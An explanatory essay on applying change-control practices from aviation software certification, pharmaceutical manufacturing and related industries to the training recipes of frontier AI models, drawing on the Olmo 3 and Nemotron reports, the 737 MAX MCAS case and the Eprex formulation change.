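# Change control for frontier AI training: lessons from aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power

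## What is a training recipe, and what does it mean to control changes to it?

A training recipe is everything that determines how a developer trains an AI model: the data, the code, the settings, the practice tasks, the graders that score the model's answers, and the order of the stages. A training run carries out the recipe once and produces a model. Change control is the rule that nobody may alter an approved item until someone has written down the proposed change, assessed it, and obtained approval from a person or body with the authority to refuse. Aircraft makers, drug manufacturers and nuclear plants work under such rules. Several proposals would have AI labs adopt a similar rule, requiring formal sign-off before anyone alters the recipe for their strongest models.

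### The stages of training

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts practice tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the optimiser makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

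The companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish little about their recipes, so the clearest view comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest recent accounts. It is the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the models along with their data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The larger Olmo model has 32 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. It was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of richer material, and then trained on long documents. Fine-tuning used about 2.25 million worked examples, followed by 200,000 pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. Reinforcement learning came last, with about 105,000 tasks. The whole sequence took roughly 56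 days on 1,024 processors, and the stages before fine-tuning took all but nine of those days.

The arithmetic of the last stage shows why tasks and graders matter so much. For each task the Olmo model writes a group of *G* answers. The grader gives answer *i* a score *r_i*, and the training signal for that answer is its advantage:

*A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)*

Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If every answer gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the task has no effect. For the 7-billion-weight version, the team therefore had the model try each task eight times beforehand and threw out the tasks it solved more than 62.5% of the time.

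### The parts that can change

Almost every part of a recipe is a choice that someone could have made differently.

- The data mixture. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, which makes 480 bins, and had to settle how heavily to draw on each. One of their example schedules discards the bottom 40% of a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times.
- The filters. Rules about length, language, repetition and spam cut the Olmo web collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.
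- The optimiser and numerical settings. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model with 550 billion weights, describes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision in one part of the calculation, made for speed. About 8 trillion tokens into pretraining the model's error began to climb. The engineers blamed the switch, went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored the old setting.
- The practice tasks. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a smaller sibling, counts 21 task environments and 37 datasets for reinforcement learning alone.
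- The graders. For Olmo, a program compares mathematical answers with a reference and another runs code against test cases. Another company's language model, Qwen3 32B, scores open-ended chat between 0 and 1.
- Written behavioural guidelines. NVIDIA matched each safety prompt for Ultra with a response policy and had a model write answers that follow it. A reworded policy would yield different training examples.
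- The models that generate data. Ultra's fine-tuning examples came in large part from DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, GLM and GPT-OSS models, so NVIDIA's recipe has ingredients whose own recipes NVIDIA does not control.

Developers can also add or remove whole stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps most of the previous version's steps after pretraining but replaces one entire reinforcement-learning stage with distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of other models. The length of a stage can also affect the resulting model. The Olmo team first stopped reinforcement learning at 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 and released the result as version 3.1. The model's score on the team's safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while a measure of chat quality fell by five points.

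A recipe can also change during a run. Ultra's pretraining broke down a second time at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA's engineers never found the cause. They returned to an earlier checkpoint, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) sooner, and cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

Describing a change precisely is difficult. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, list 48 techniques for altering an existing model. They point out that "fine-tuning" alone can mean adjusting all the weights, adjusting some of them, or training a small add-on. If a form records only "fine-tuned the model", a reviewer can't tell which of these was done.

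### How developers accept a change

With this many choices, nobody can test every combination at full size. Developers usually try a change at small scale, then merge it into the main recipe if it improves results on benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score).

The small trial for Olmo's midtraining data is called a "microanneal". The team mixes 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text and continues training an existing model on them. They compare the resulting model with one given 10 billion tokens of web text instead. A promising candidate then goes into an integration test, which is a full 100-billion-token run on the combined mixture, followed by brief fine-tuning to check that the gain remains. For mathematics, the team considered 25 sources, ran 80 microanneals and kept five sources.

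There were five main rounds of integration tests. Between the first and the fifth, the average mathematics score rose from 47.4 to 57.1, but the score on a test of filling gaps in computer code rose to 31.9 in the third round and fell back to 29.4 by the fifth. The team also tested a mixture deliberately weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning. It scored higher than the final mixture in mathematics (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on multiple-choice questions outside the sciences (69.6 against 77.4).

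Other developers work in much the same way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested four data mixtures for 10 billion tokens each, then trained for 150 billion tokens on the only one that improved every benchmark. NVIDIA tested new legal data on a model with 30 billion weights. The model's average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7, and NVIDIA added the data to the recipe for Ultra, which is about eighteen times larger.

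These trials catch mistakes, including ones that few people would have predicted. When the Olmo team left in the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation, the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had begun to output the markers, and the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When the team used ordinary text for the same conversational layout, the score was 46.02. The trial exposed the problem because it affected a score the team was already tracking.

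A side effect outside the chosen tests would not block a merge, and the benchmarks behind Olmo's base-model decisions favour science, medical knowledge, mathematics and code. Ettinger and colleagues also write that reinforcement-learning experiments took too long and were too expensive for them to try the full range of datasets and algorithms. They developed the task mixture on the 7-billion-weight model and used it unchanged for the 32-billion-weight model.

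### The change-control cycle

Engineers in older industries put more steps between proposing a change and making it. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes a general version of this process as part of configuration management, which means keeping the requirements, the records and the actual product in agreement as people change them. The process runs roughly as follows.

1. Baseline. The organisation fixes an approved, recorded description of the item as it stands. Every later change is a departure from that description.
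2. Proposal. Someone writes down what they want to change and why.
3. Classification. The change gets a class, which decides how much evidence it needs and who must approve it. For NASA a change is major if it has significant impact, for example on safety, cost, the specification or compatibility with connected products. A minor change corrects documents or processes and leaves parts interchangeable.
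4. Impact analysis. Before anything changes, someone assesses in writing what else the change could affect.
5. Approval. At NASA a configuration control board decides. Its chair holds the authority to change the project, and its members can commit the teams they represent. If the change touches an external interface, every affected party has to agree.
6. Implementation. Staff make the change as approved.
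7. Verification. Auditors inspect the product and its documents to confirm that the two match and that the product still performs as required.
8. Record. The organisation logs the proposal from start to finish, with the reasons for the decision, and the amended description becomes the new baseline.

NASA treats waivers separately. A waiver releases a project from a requirement in writing but leaves the baseline unchanged, so that the exception does not become the standard for the next change.

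Like this cycle, the process for choosing Olmo's data includes proposals and trials, and its public record is unusually complete. It differs most in steps 3 to 5, where the deciding evidence for a change is a better benchmark score. An impact analysis looks for what else the change might affect, including things that no benchmark in the suite covers, and someone with the power to reject the change has to read it.

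### Version control and release decisions

Change control requires more than a version-control system such as Git, which stores every edit to a set of files, with its author and date, and can restore any earlier state. Git records harmful edits as well as useful ones. NASA's handbook lists version control as one of many features to look for in configuration software, along with e-mail notification. Change control also covers who has authority over changes. An early edition of NASA's software engineering requirements had each project designate who could authorise changes, and who could make them, at every level of control. Many software teams add code review, in which a colleague must approve an edit before it enters the main copy. This is closer to change control, but the reviewer usually checks that the code works as intended, and correct code can still train a model to behave badly.

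Even the recording is a larger job for AI. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) treats a system's behaviour as a function of its code, data, data transformations, model, prompts and computing environment. To reproduce an old behaviour, a team needs a record of all six as they were at the time.

A release decision does involve judgement, but it comes at the other end. It concerns the finished model and whether to let people use it. Alenezi defines such a gate as a procedure that accepts or rejects a system after testing it on a limited sample. The acceptable systems are those whose every measured quality stays within its threshold, and the gate is sound at level δ if

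*P(gate accepts | system is not acceptable) ≤ δ*

The guarantee covers only the qualities that someone chose to measure. It also comes late, after the developer has paid for the run and combined dozens of recipe changes in one set of weights. By then, the developer may also have used the model to write or grade data for the next model.

### Changes made by machines

The question has become pressing for two reasons. First, AI systems now propose and carry out many recipe changes themselves, at a faster pace than review boards are used to meeting. Second, models help to train their successors, which creates a model lineage, a chain in which earlier models supply weights, data or grades for later ones.

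NVIDIA's documents trace one such lineage through 2026. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the new Super model started from the old Super's weights and then learned from Ultra's outputs for a trillion tokens. Lightning started from a smaller model and learned from the old Super. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a grader from the Ultra project scores another model during reinforcement learning. A fault in Ultra's recipe could therefore reach the new Super through Ultra's outputs and this other model through the grader's scores.

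Sometimes a single model does several of these jobs. To produce training text in twelve Indian languages, NVIDIA had Google's Gemma 4 translate English documents, grade its own translations from 0 to 100, and rewrite any that scored below 75. The engineers acknowledge that the model may favour its own work, and people reviewed only a sample of the documents.

Machine-written practice tasks are also an established technique. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates, repairs and checks coding-style environments until 100 pass. These environments then serve as reinforcement-learning tasks for models of up to 35 billion weights.

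Suppose an AI research agent at a frontier lab proposes to replace 3% of the reinforcement-learning tasks with machine-written ones, after a small trial in which coding scores rose by two points. In a pool the size of Olmo's, 3% would be about 3,100 tasks.

A two-point gain is respectable, but much of it could be luck if it comes from a single small trial. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their coding tests on the same models, the scores typically varied by less than half a point. Retraining produced more variation, and two of their midtraining runs that differed only in the random seed ended up about 1.3 points apart in mathematics.

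Normally, the result would probably be enough to justify using the new tasks in a larger run. Under change control, someone would first have to decide whether the change is major or minor, and the proposal lacks the information needed to do that. It omits which tasks would be removed, what would grade the new ones, and whether performance changed on anything other than coding.

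## How does aviation decide whether a software change needs new approval?

An aircraft maker also has to classify a change to flight software before making it. Software standards require more checking when a failure could cause more harm, and under aircraft design law, the approval needed depends on how much the change affects the aircraft. Both applied when Boeing gave a piece of 737 MAX software more control over the aircraft, but they did not prevent two crashes that killed 346 people.

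### Software levels

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software. RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to meet the law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has matching guidance.

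Safety engineers first work out what could happen to the aircraft if a function failed or malfunctioned. The worst of these outcomes determines the level of the software behind that function. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists the levels and their objectives, and the standard's tables show which objectives need an independent checker.

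| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major: notable loss of function, much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
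| D | Minor: slightly reduced capability or comfort | 26 | 2 | No set coverage |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Passenger entertainment is a typical Level E system, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).

An objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, such as "high-level requirements are verifiable". The developer can choose the method if the regulator agrees. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but far more of them need independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. At Levels C and D, only quality assurance must be independent. Level B adds independent checks that the requirements are accurate, that the code complies with them, and that the tests cover the code. Level A extends these checks to the software's architecture and the test procedures.

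Suppose a program engages the autopilot if the pilot has selected it and at least one of two sensors is working. For statement coverage, the tests only have to run every line. For decision coverage, the combined condition must be true in at least one test and false in another. At Level A, the tests must also show that each of the three inputs can change the outcome by itself. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough. In general, *n* independent inputs need at least *n* + 1 tests, out of 2^*n* combinations.

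Developers also have to trace each requirement through to code and tests. Umer's example is an autopilot's altitude hold. Engineers break the aircraft-level requirement into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They link each piece of code to a low-level requirement, and each requirement to its tests and their results. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. When a requirement changes, engineers can use the same links to find the code and tests they need to recheck.

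### Baselines, problem reports and control categories

In *Explicate '78*, a study for the FAA, the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C. The standard rarely explains why meeting a set of objectives is enough, and where it gave no reason, they did not invent one. The case for configuration management is clearer. Baselines make it possible to trace an item to the versions of other items it came from. Problem reports keep defects from being forgotten after someone notices them. Change review spares a team from redoing every stage of development in full each time a defect forces a change.

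A problem report describes the fault, the items it affects and the proposed correction. Reviewers then confirm that the list of affected items is complete, assess the effect on safety-related requirements, and decide what to do. They must also report the result to the engineers responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment. Separate records list every item needed to build the software and the tools used, because a different compiler version can produce slightly different machine code from the same source code.

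DO-178C puts records into two control categories. Category 1 records require baselines, problem reports, change review, tracking and formal release. For Category 2 records, the developer must identify each version, protect it from unauthorised changes and be able to retrieve it, but does not need to formally review each change. Source code is in Category 1, and test results are in Category 2. Test procedures are in Category 1 at Levels A and B but Category 2 at Levels C and D. Holloway and Graydon found that two of the standard's tables give different categories for tracing records at Level C.

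### Impact analysis and tool qualification

After changing approved software, a developer may need to repeat only some of the verification. The developer carries out a change impact analysis to find out how far the change reaches and which checks to repeat, performs those checks, and summarises the results for the regulator. Under FAA guidance, anyone modifying older software should also look at its service history first and fix any known faults in the process that produced it.

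A companion document, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), describes what a good analysis covers. It starts from a specific released baseline and lists the problem reports to close and the functions to add or activate. It then considers changes to:

- the software level
- the development and test environment, processes and tools
- the processor and other hardware
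- configuration data, especially settings that turn functions on or off
- interfaces, requirements, design and code.

For the last of these, the analysis has to cover the parts that the change affects as well as those the developer edited. A two-line edit can therefore require a lot of testing if other components depend on those lines. The FAA recommends the list but does not require it.

Tools need approval of their own when a developer relies on their output without checking it. This approval is called tool qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, governs it. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a faulty test program can only miss one, so the generator has to meet stricter requirements. Of the five qualification levels, 1 is the strictest. A code generator for Level A software needs level 1, and one for Level D software needs level 4. A test tool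 needs only level 5, or level 4 if the developer also uses it to justify skipping other work on Level A or B software. A change to the tool or its operating environment also requires an impact analysis. In a training recipe, the closest counterpart to the code generator would be a model that writes training data, and the closest to the test program an evaluation whose results nobody rechecks.

This process requires many people. At the flight-control company Umer describes, a team has five to ten software developers and another 12 to 20 specialists in configuration management, quality assurance, testing and certification. The company used to release software about once a year, by which time some features were obsolete. After it reorganised the work into short cycles, effort per requirement fell by 76% and the software still met the Level A objectives. However, Umer compared only two projects,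 so differences between them could explain part of the gain.

### Minor, major and significant changes

US law regulates changes to the aircraft's type design, which is the approved design behind every aircraft of that model. The current rules are in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under section 21.93, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics, or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. (This has nothing to do with a "major" failure in the software standard.)

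A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, before sending the FAA any data. For a major change, it must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the regulations, and certify in writing that they do. Before then, it can test-fly a modified aircraft under an experimental certificate.

Under section 21.101, the changed-product rule, a manufacturer must normally meet the edition of the safety standards in force when it applies for approval of the change. It may use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", that the change does not affect the area in question, or that meeting the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it alters the product's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions used to certify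 the product.

The FAA must consider each change together with all earlier relevant ones. Otherwise a manufacturer could turn an old design into a very different aircraft through a series of changes that were not significant individually. The agency's guidance on the rule, FAA (2022), has a section on these cumulative effects. Section 21.19 requires a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole design again.

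The rule's earlier wording required the whole changed product to comply with current standards. In 2012 the FAA narrowed this to the change and the areas it affects, which it said had always been the intention. The rule therefore depends heavily on identifying the affected areas correctly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. The new model had larger engines, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres its nose rose too easily to satisfy the handling rules. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

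MCAS was originally designed to activate only at high speed, when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds after flight tests revealed a similar handling problem there. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger the system. MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. The stabiliser's nose-down travel was a little under five degrees, so two uncorrected activations could use up nearly all of it.

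Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and both crews lost control of their aircraft.

Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, two steps below catastrophic, and kept that classification when it expanded the system. According to Indonesia's 2019 accident report on the Lion Air crash, the rules therefore did not require the more rigorous analyses that trace how individual faults combine. Boeing also had not considered repeated activations.

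The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the simulator tests that supported the classification. Boeing's test pilots had experienced the stabiliser moving without their command, but the tests had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause it. The accident crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and several other warnings.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the movement within about four seconds. The House of Representatives' transport committee found in its September 2020 final report that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the FAA did not.

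Knowledge of the 2016 change was just as patchy. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about it, while key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. (A jury acquitted one of them, the only one charged, the following year.)

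An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that separate groups had each received only fragments of the information about MCAS, and that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function of the aircraft.

The MCAS code did what its requirements specified, so checking it more strictly against them would not have helped. Nine months before the Lion Air crash, Holloway and Graydon pointed out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply sound requirements and assign the right level. If that process goes wrong, software that meets its requirements can still be dangerous. They also questioned whether the two processes could remain separate as aircraft came to depend more on software.

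### Delegated approval

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's documentation and third-party validation as a model for AI developers. At Boeing, though, the company's own employees did much of the validation, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization that lets a manufacturer's staff approve work on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the inspector general.

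The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that, without delegation, the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also usually know a design better than any outsider, but their careers depend on the company. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which the House committee published, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

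The committee also reported that in 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing trim system, and an employee with delegated FAA authority agreed.

Delegation made it easier for facts like these to stay inside Boeing, though I don't think it is entirely to blame. FAA staff had the authority to refuse approval throughout, but many of them did not know there was anything to refuse.

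### What changed afterwards

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without pilot input. The FAA approves each company employee who will act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. The FAA must also validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of safety assessments for critical systems.

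In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that a reorganisation at Boeing had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the authorised employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them.

Reform of the changed-product rule has been slower. The international panel recommended assessing every change in the context of the whole aircraft, and the Act directed the FAA to pursue this. As of August 2026, section 21.101 still covered only the change and the areas it affects, and kept the same two tests for whether a change is automatically significant.

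### Machine-learned components

DO-178C suits software that people write from requirements. It fits neural networks poorly, because no low-level requirement explains why a weight is 0.31 rather than 0.29. Code coverage also means little, because a simple network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single test can run every line of its code and show almost nothing about how it will behave on other inputs.

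SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. Its initial gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why regulators could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that the configuration management in one of those standards, DO-178C, can still apply to any kind of data, though very large datasets may need special attention. A training set can therefore have a baseline and a change history, as source code does.

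EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out an approach called learning assurance for machine-learning components. The developer first defines the conditions in which the component will operate, such as the range of weather, lighting and runway types for a landing camera. They then show that the data are accurate and represent those conditions, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. After training, they check that the model performs well on data it has not seen and copes with disturbed inputs. They repeat these checks once the model is running on the aircraft's hardware, because converting it for that hardware can change its behaviour. This is a form of control over the training recipe, but its purpose is to support the approval of one finished model.

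A machine-learning model has to stay frozen in service. EASA's guidance covers models that learn before approval and then keep fixed weights. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays as it was when the FAA assessed it, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Retraining a frozen model produces a new design, and the developer has to put it through change control like any other modification. Freezing the model gives the regulator a fixed version to approve, but it slows improvement.

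The committee's main standard has two numbers, ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A draft went out for public consultation in August 2025. In a presentation to the FAA that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee said it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

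Even if the committee met its June target, ED-324 leaves open questions about reinforcement learning, which frontier labs use heavily. EUROCAE planned a separate paper on the method, including an analysis of the gaps in the standard, but did not expect to publish it until June 2027.

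## How do drug makers control changes to a process whose product cannot be fully tested?

Makers of biological medicines, such as vaccines, antibodies and hormones, cannot learn everything important about the finished product by examining it, a difficulty similar to the one neural networks create for aviation standards. Regulators therefore approve the manufacturing process together with the medicine, and a company that changes the process must show that the medicine has not become worse.

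### Why testing the product is not enough

An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, and a chemist can confirm the position of each, but an antibody has more than 20,000. Companies make antibodies in tanks of genetically engineered cells, which attach chains of sugars to the protein in slightly different ways each time, so every batch is a mixture of closely related molecules. A change in temperature, nutrients or tank size can shift the mixture. The shift may be harmless, or it may alter how quickly the body clears the medicine or whether the immune system attacks it, and chemists cannot always determine which from laboratory tests.

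Some tests also destroy what they examine. In the standard sterility test for a large batch of injections, the laboratory opens 20 containers and checks whether anything grows. If a fraction *p* of the containers hold microbes, the chance of finding at least one of them is

*1 − (1 − p)^20*

If one container in a hundred is contaminated, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a contaminated one. So the manufacturer has to rely on a sterilisation process it has already shown to work.

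The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on good manufacturing practice, *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), advises manufacturers to build quality into the product because "testing alone cannot be relied on" to ensure it.

### The quality unit

Every company that makes drugs for the US market must have a quality control unit. Its powers are in the eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. The unit can approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs, including drugs that a contractor makes. It can inspect production records to check that nobody made an error or, if somebody did, that the company fully investigated it. It also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects the drug's quality. (A specification is the list of tests that a batch must pass, with the acceptable results.)

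A production manager cannot change a procedure alone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the departments concerned draft, review and approve the change, and the quality unit must then approve it too. Production staff document each step as they perform it, and must record and justify any departure from the written procedure.

The regulation gives the quality unit its authority but does not explicitly require it to be independent. The FDA says in its guidance that it normally expects the development, manufacturing and quality units to be independent of one another. In very limited circumstances, one person can do both production and quality work, and the FDA then recommends that a qualified colleague from outside production periodically review the quality work. Engineers and development scientists design the process, including its temperatures and timings, and the quality unit decides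 whether their case for it is good enough.

Regulators and drug companies agree common technical standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose Q10 guideline describes how change control fits into a company's wider quality system. Hughes's *Change Management* describes a cycle much like NASA's, but with two separate decisions. The company first decides whether to develop a proposal and, after an evaluation, decides whether to implement it.

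Like the Boeing staff who approved work for the FAA, members of a quality unit work for the company whose products they judge. They have a clear legal power to refuse, but companies do not always respect it. For years, FDA inspectors' most common finding at drug plants was that the quality unit's procedures were unwritten or not fully followed.

### Four tiers of change

The quality unit's approval is enough inside the company, but the company must also tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in a drug's approved application. The tier of a change depends on how much harm it could do, and determines how soon the company must tell the FDA. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) contains the rules for conventional drugs, and its *Changes to an approved application* contains nearly identical rules for biological medicines. The FDA (2004)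 set out the tiers in a rule that took effect in June of that year.

| Tier | Potential to harm the product | When the company may sell the changed product | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | New cell line, different inactive ingredient, new sterilisation method |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless the agency objects | Different equipment for a larger scale in the finishing steps |
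| Immediate notice | Moderate, but of a kind the FDA has designated | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | An extra quality test |
| Annual report | Minimal | At once | Less colouring, a code engraved on a tablet |

The FDA usually aims to decide on prior approvals within four months. During the 30-day wait, it can tell the company that the change belongs in the top tier or that information is missing, and the company must then hold the product back. If the FDA rejects a change after the resulting product has gone on sale, it can order the company to stop distributing that product. A maker of biological medicines that repeatedly breaks the rules may have to obtain prior approval for every change.

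All these waiting times apply to distribution. While it waits, a company can install new equipment and produce batches at its own expense, but it cannot sell the batches. It must also assess changes in every tier, including the lowest, before selling the product. The annual report must contain the test data and a statement that the company assessed the change.

The tiers make it much easier for a company to tighten its own checks than to relax them. A company can add a quality test to a conventional drug's specification and notify the FDA the same day, but it normally needs prior approval to loosen the specification. The exception is a change to match an official compendium, the published book of drug standards, which requires 30 days' notice.

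The right tier also depends on what an ingredient does. The FDA's *Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Changes to an Approved Application* (2021) covers products including vaccines, blood-derived products and gene therapies. A vaccine maker should seek prior approval to use a new supplier for the chemical that inactivates the virus. For a new supplier of filtering material, 30 days' notice is enough. If the material has little potential to affect the product, and its use, properties and impurities stay the same, the company can report the change in its annual report.

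When a company makes several changes at once, the riskiest one generally determines the tier. The FDA says their cumulative effect may justify a higher tier than any of them would need alone. The agency can also assign a higher or lower tier than the company chose.

### Showing that the new product is comparable

After a company changes how it makes a biological medicine, it needs evidence that the product is comparable, meaning as safe and effective as before, even if it is not identical. The main guideline is another ICH text, which the FDA issued as *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

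The company first lists the foreseeable consequences of the change, including effects on later steps in the process. It then decides how similar the new product must be to the old one before comparing the two. Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

The tests in the routine specification are generally not enough for this comparison. They confirm that an ordinary batch is normal, and they measure only some of the product's characteristics. Companies should examine the same characteristic with several methods that rely on different physical or biological principles, since one method may detect a difference that another misses. They should also check whether the old tests still work, because a test designed for the old process's impurities may not detect different ones left by the new process.

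If a test result falls within the permitted range but outside the historical trend, the FDA suggests that the product may have changed and may need further study. Storage can expose other differences. For example, a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme might become detectable only after it has been degrading the medicine for months.

The comparison can end in several ways:

- The products are highly similar, and the company can treat them as comparable.
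- They look similar, but the tests are too weak to reveal differences that might matter. The company should consider better tests, or studies in animals or people.
- The tests reveal differences, but experience gives good reason to expect no harm. The products still count as comparable.
- The tests reveal differences, and harm is possible. More laboratory work is unlikely to settle the question, so the company should consider animal or human studies.
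- The differences are so large that the products are not comparable.

If the new version seems significantly safer or more effective than the old one, the two may not be comparable, and the guideline advises the company to consult the regulator. The guideline also asks companies to look for drift, in which a series of changes gradually moves the product away from the version that patients took in the original trials.

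For an approved medicine, the evidence should generally include batches made at full commercial scale. Small-scale studies can support these batches but not replace them. Rules are looser for medicines still in early trials, which will be tested further in patients anyway. The guideline assumes that one manufacturer has both the old and new versions of the medicine and can compare them directly.

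### Eprex: a small change with a rare effect

Epoetin alfa is a manufactured copy of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Many people with kidney failure need it to treat anaemia. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States as Eprex.

Until 1998, Eprex contained albumin, a protein from human blood, as a stabiliser. European regulators worried that human blood products might transmit the human form of mad cow disease, so they asked the company to remove the albumin. The company replaced it with polysorbate 80, a common detergent-like additive, and kept the active ingredient the same.

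Some patients then developed antibodies against the drug that also neutralised their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red blood cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they came to depend on transfusions. In the ten years before the change, doctors had reported only three such cases in people taking epoetin. In February 2002, Nicole Casadevall and colleagues described 13 patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

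Charles Bennett and colleagues published a wider count in the same journal in 2004. Between January 1998 and April 2004, doctors reported 175 cases in patients taking Eprex. They reported 11 for Neorecormon, a rival product, and five for Epogen, the version sold in the United States. For 2001 to 2003, Bennett's group estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for the new Eprex formula, 6 for the old one, 1 for Neorecormon and 0.2 for Epogen.

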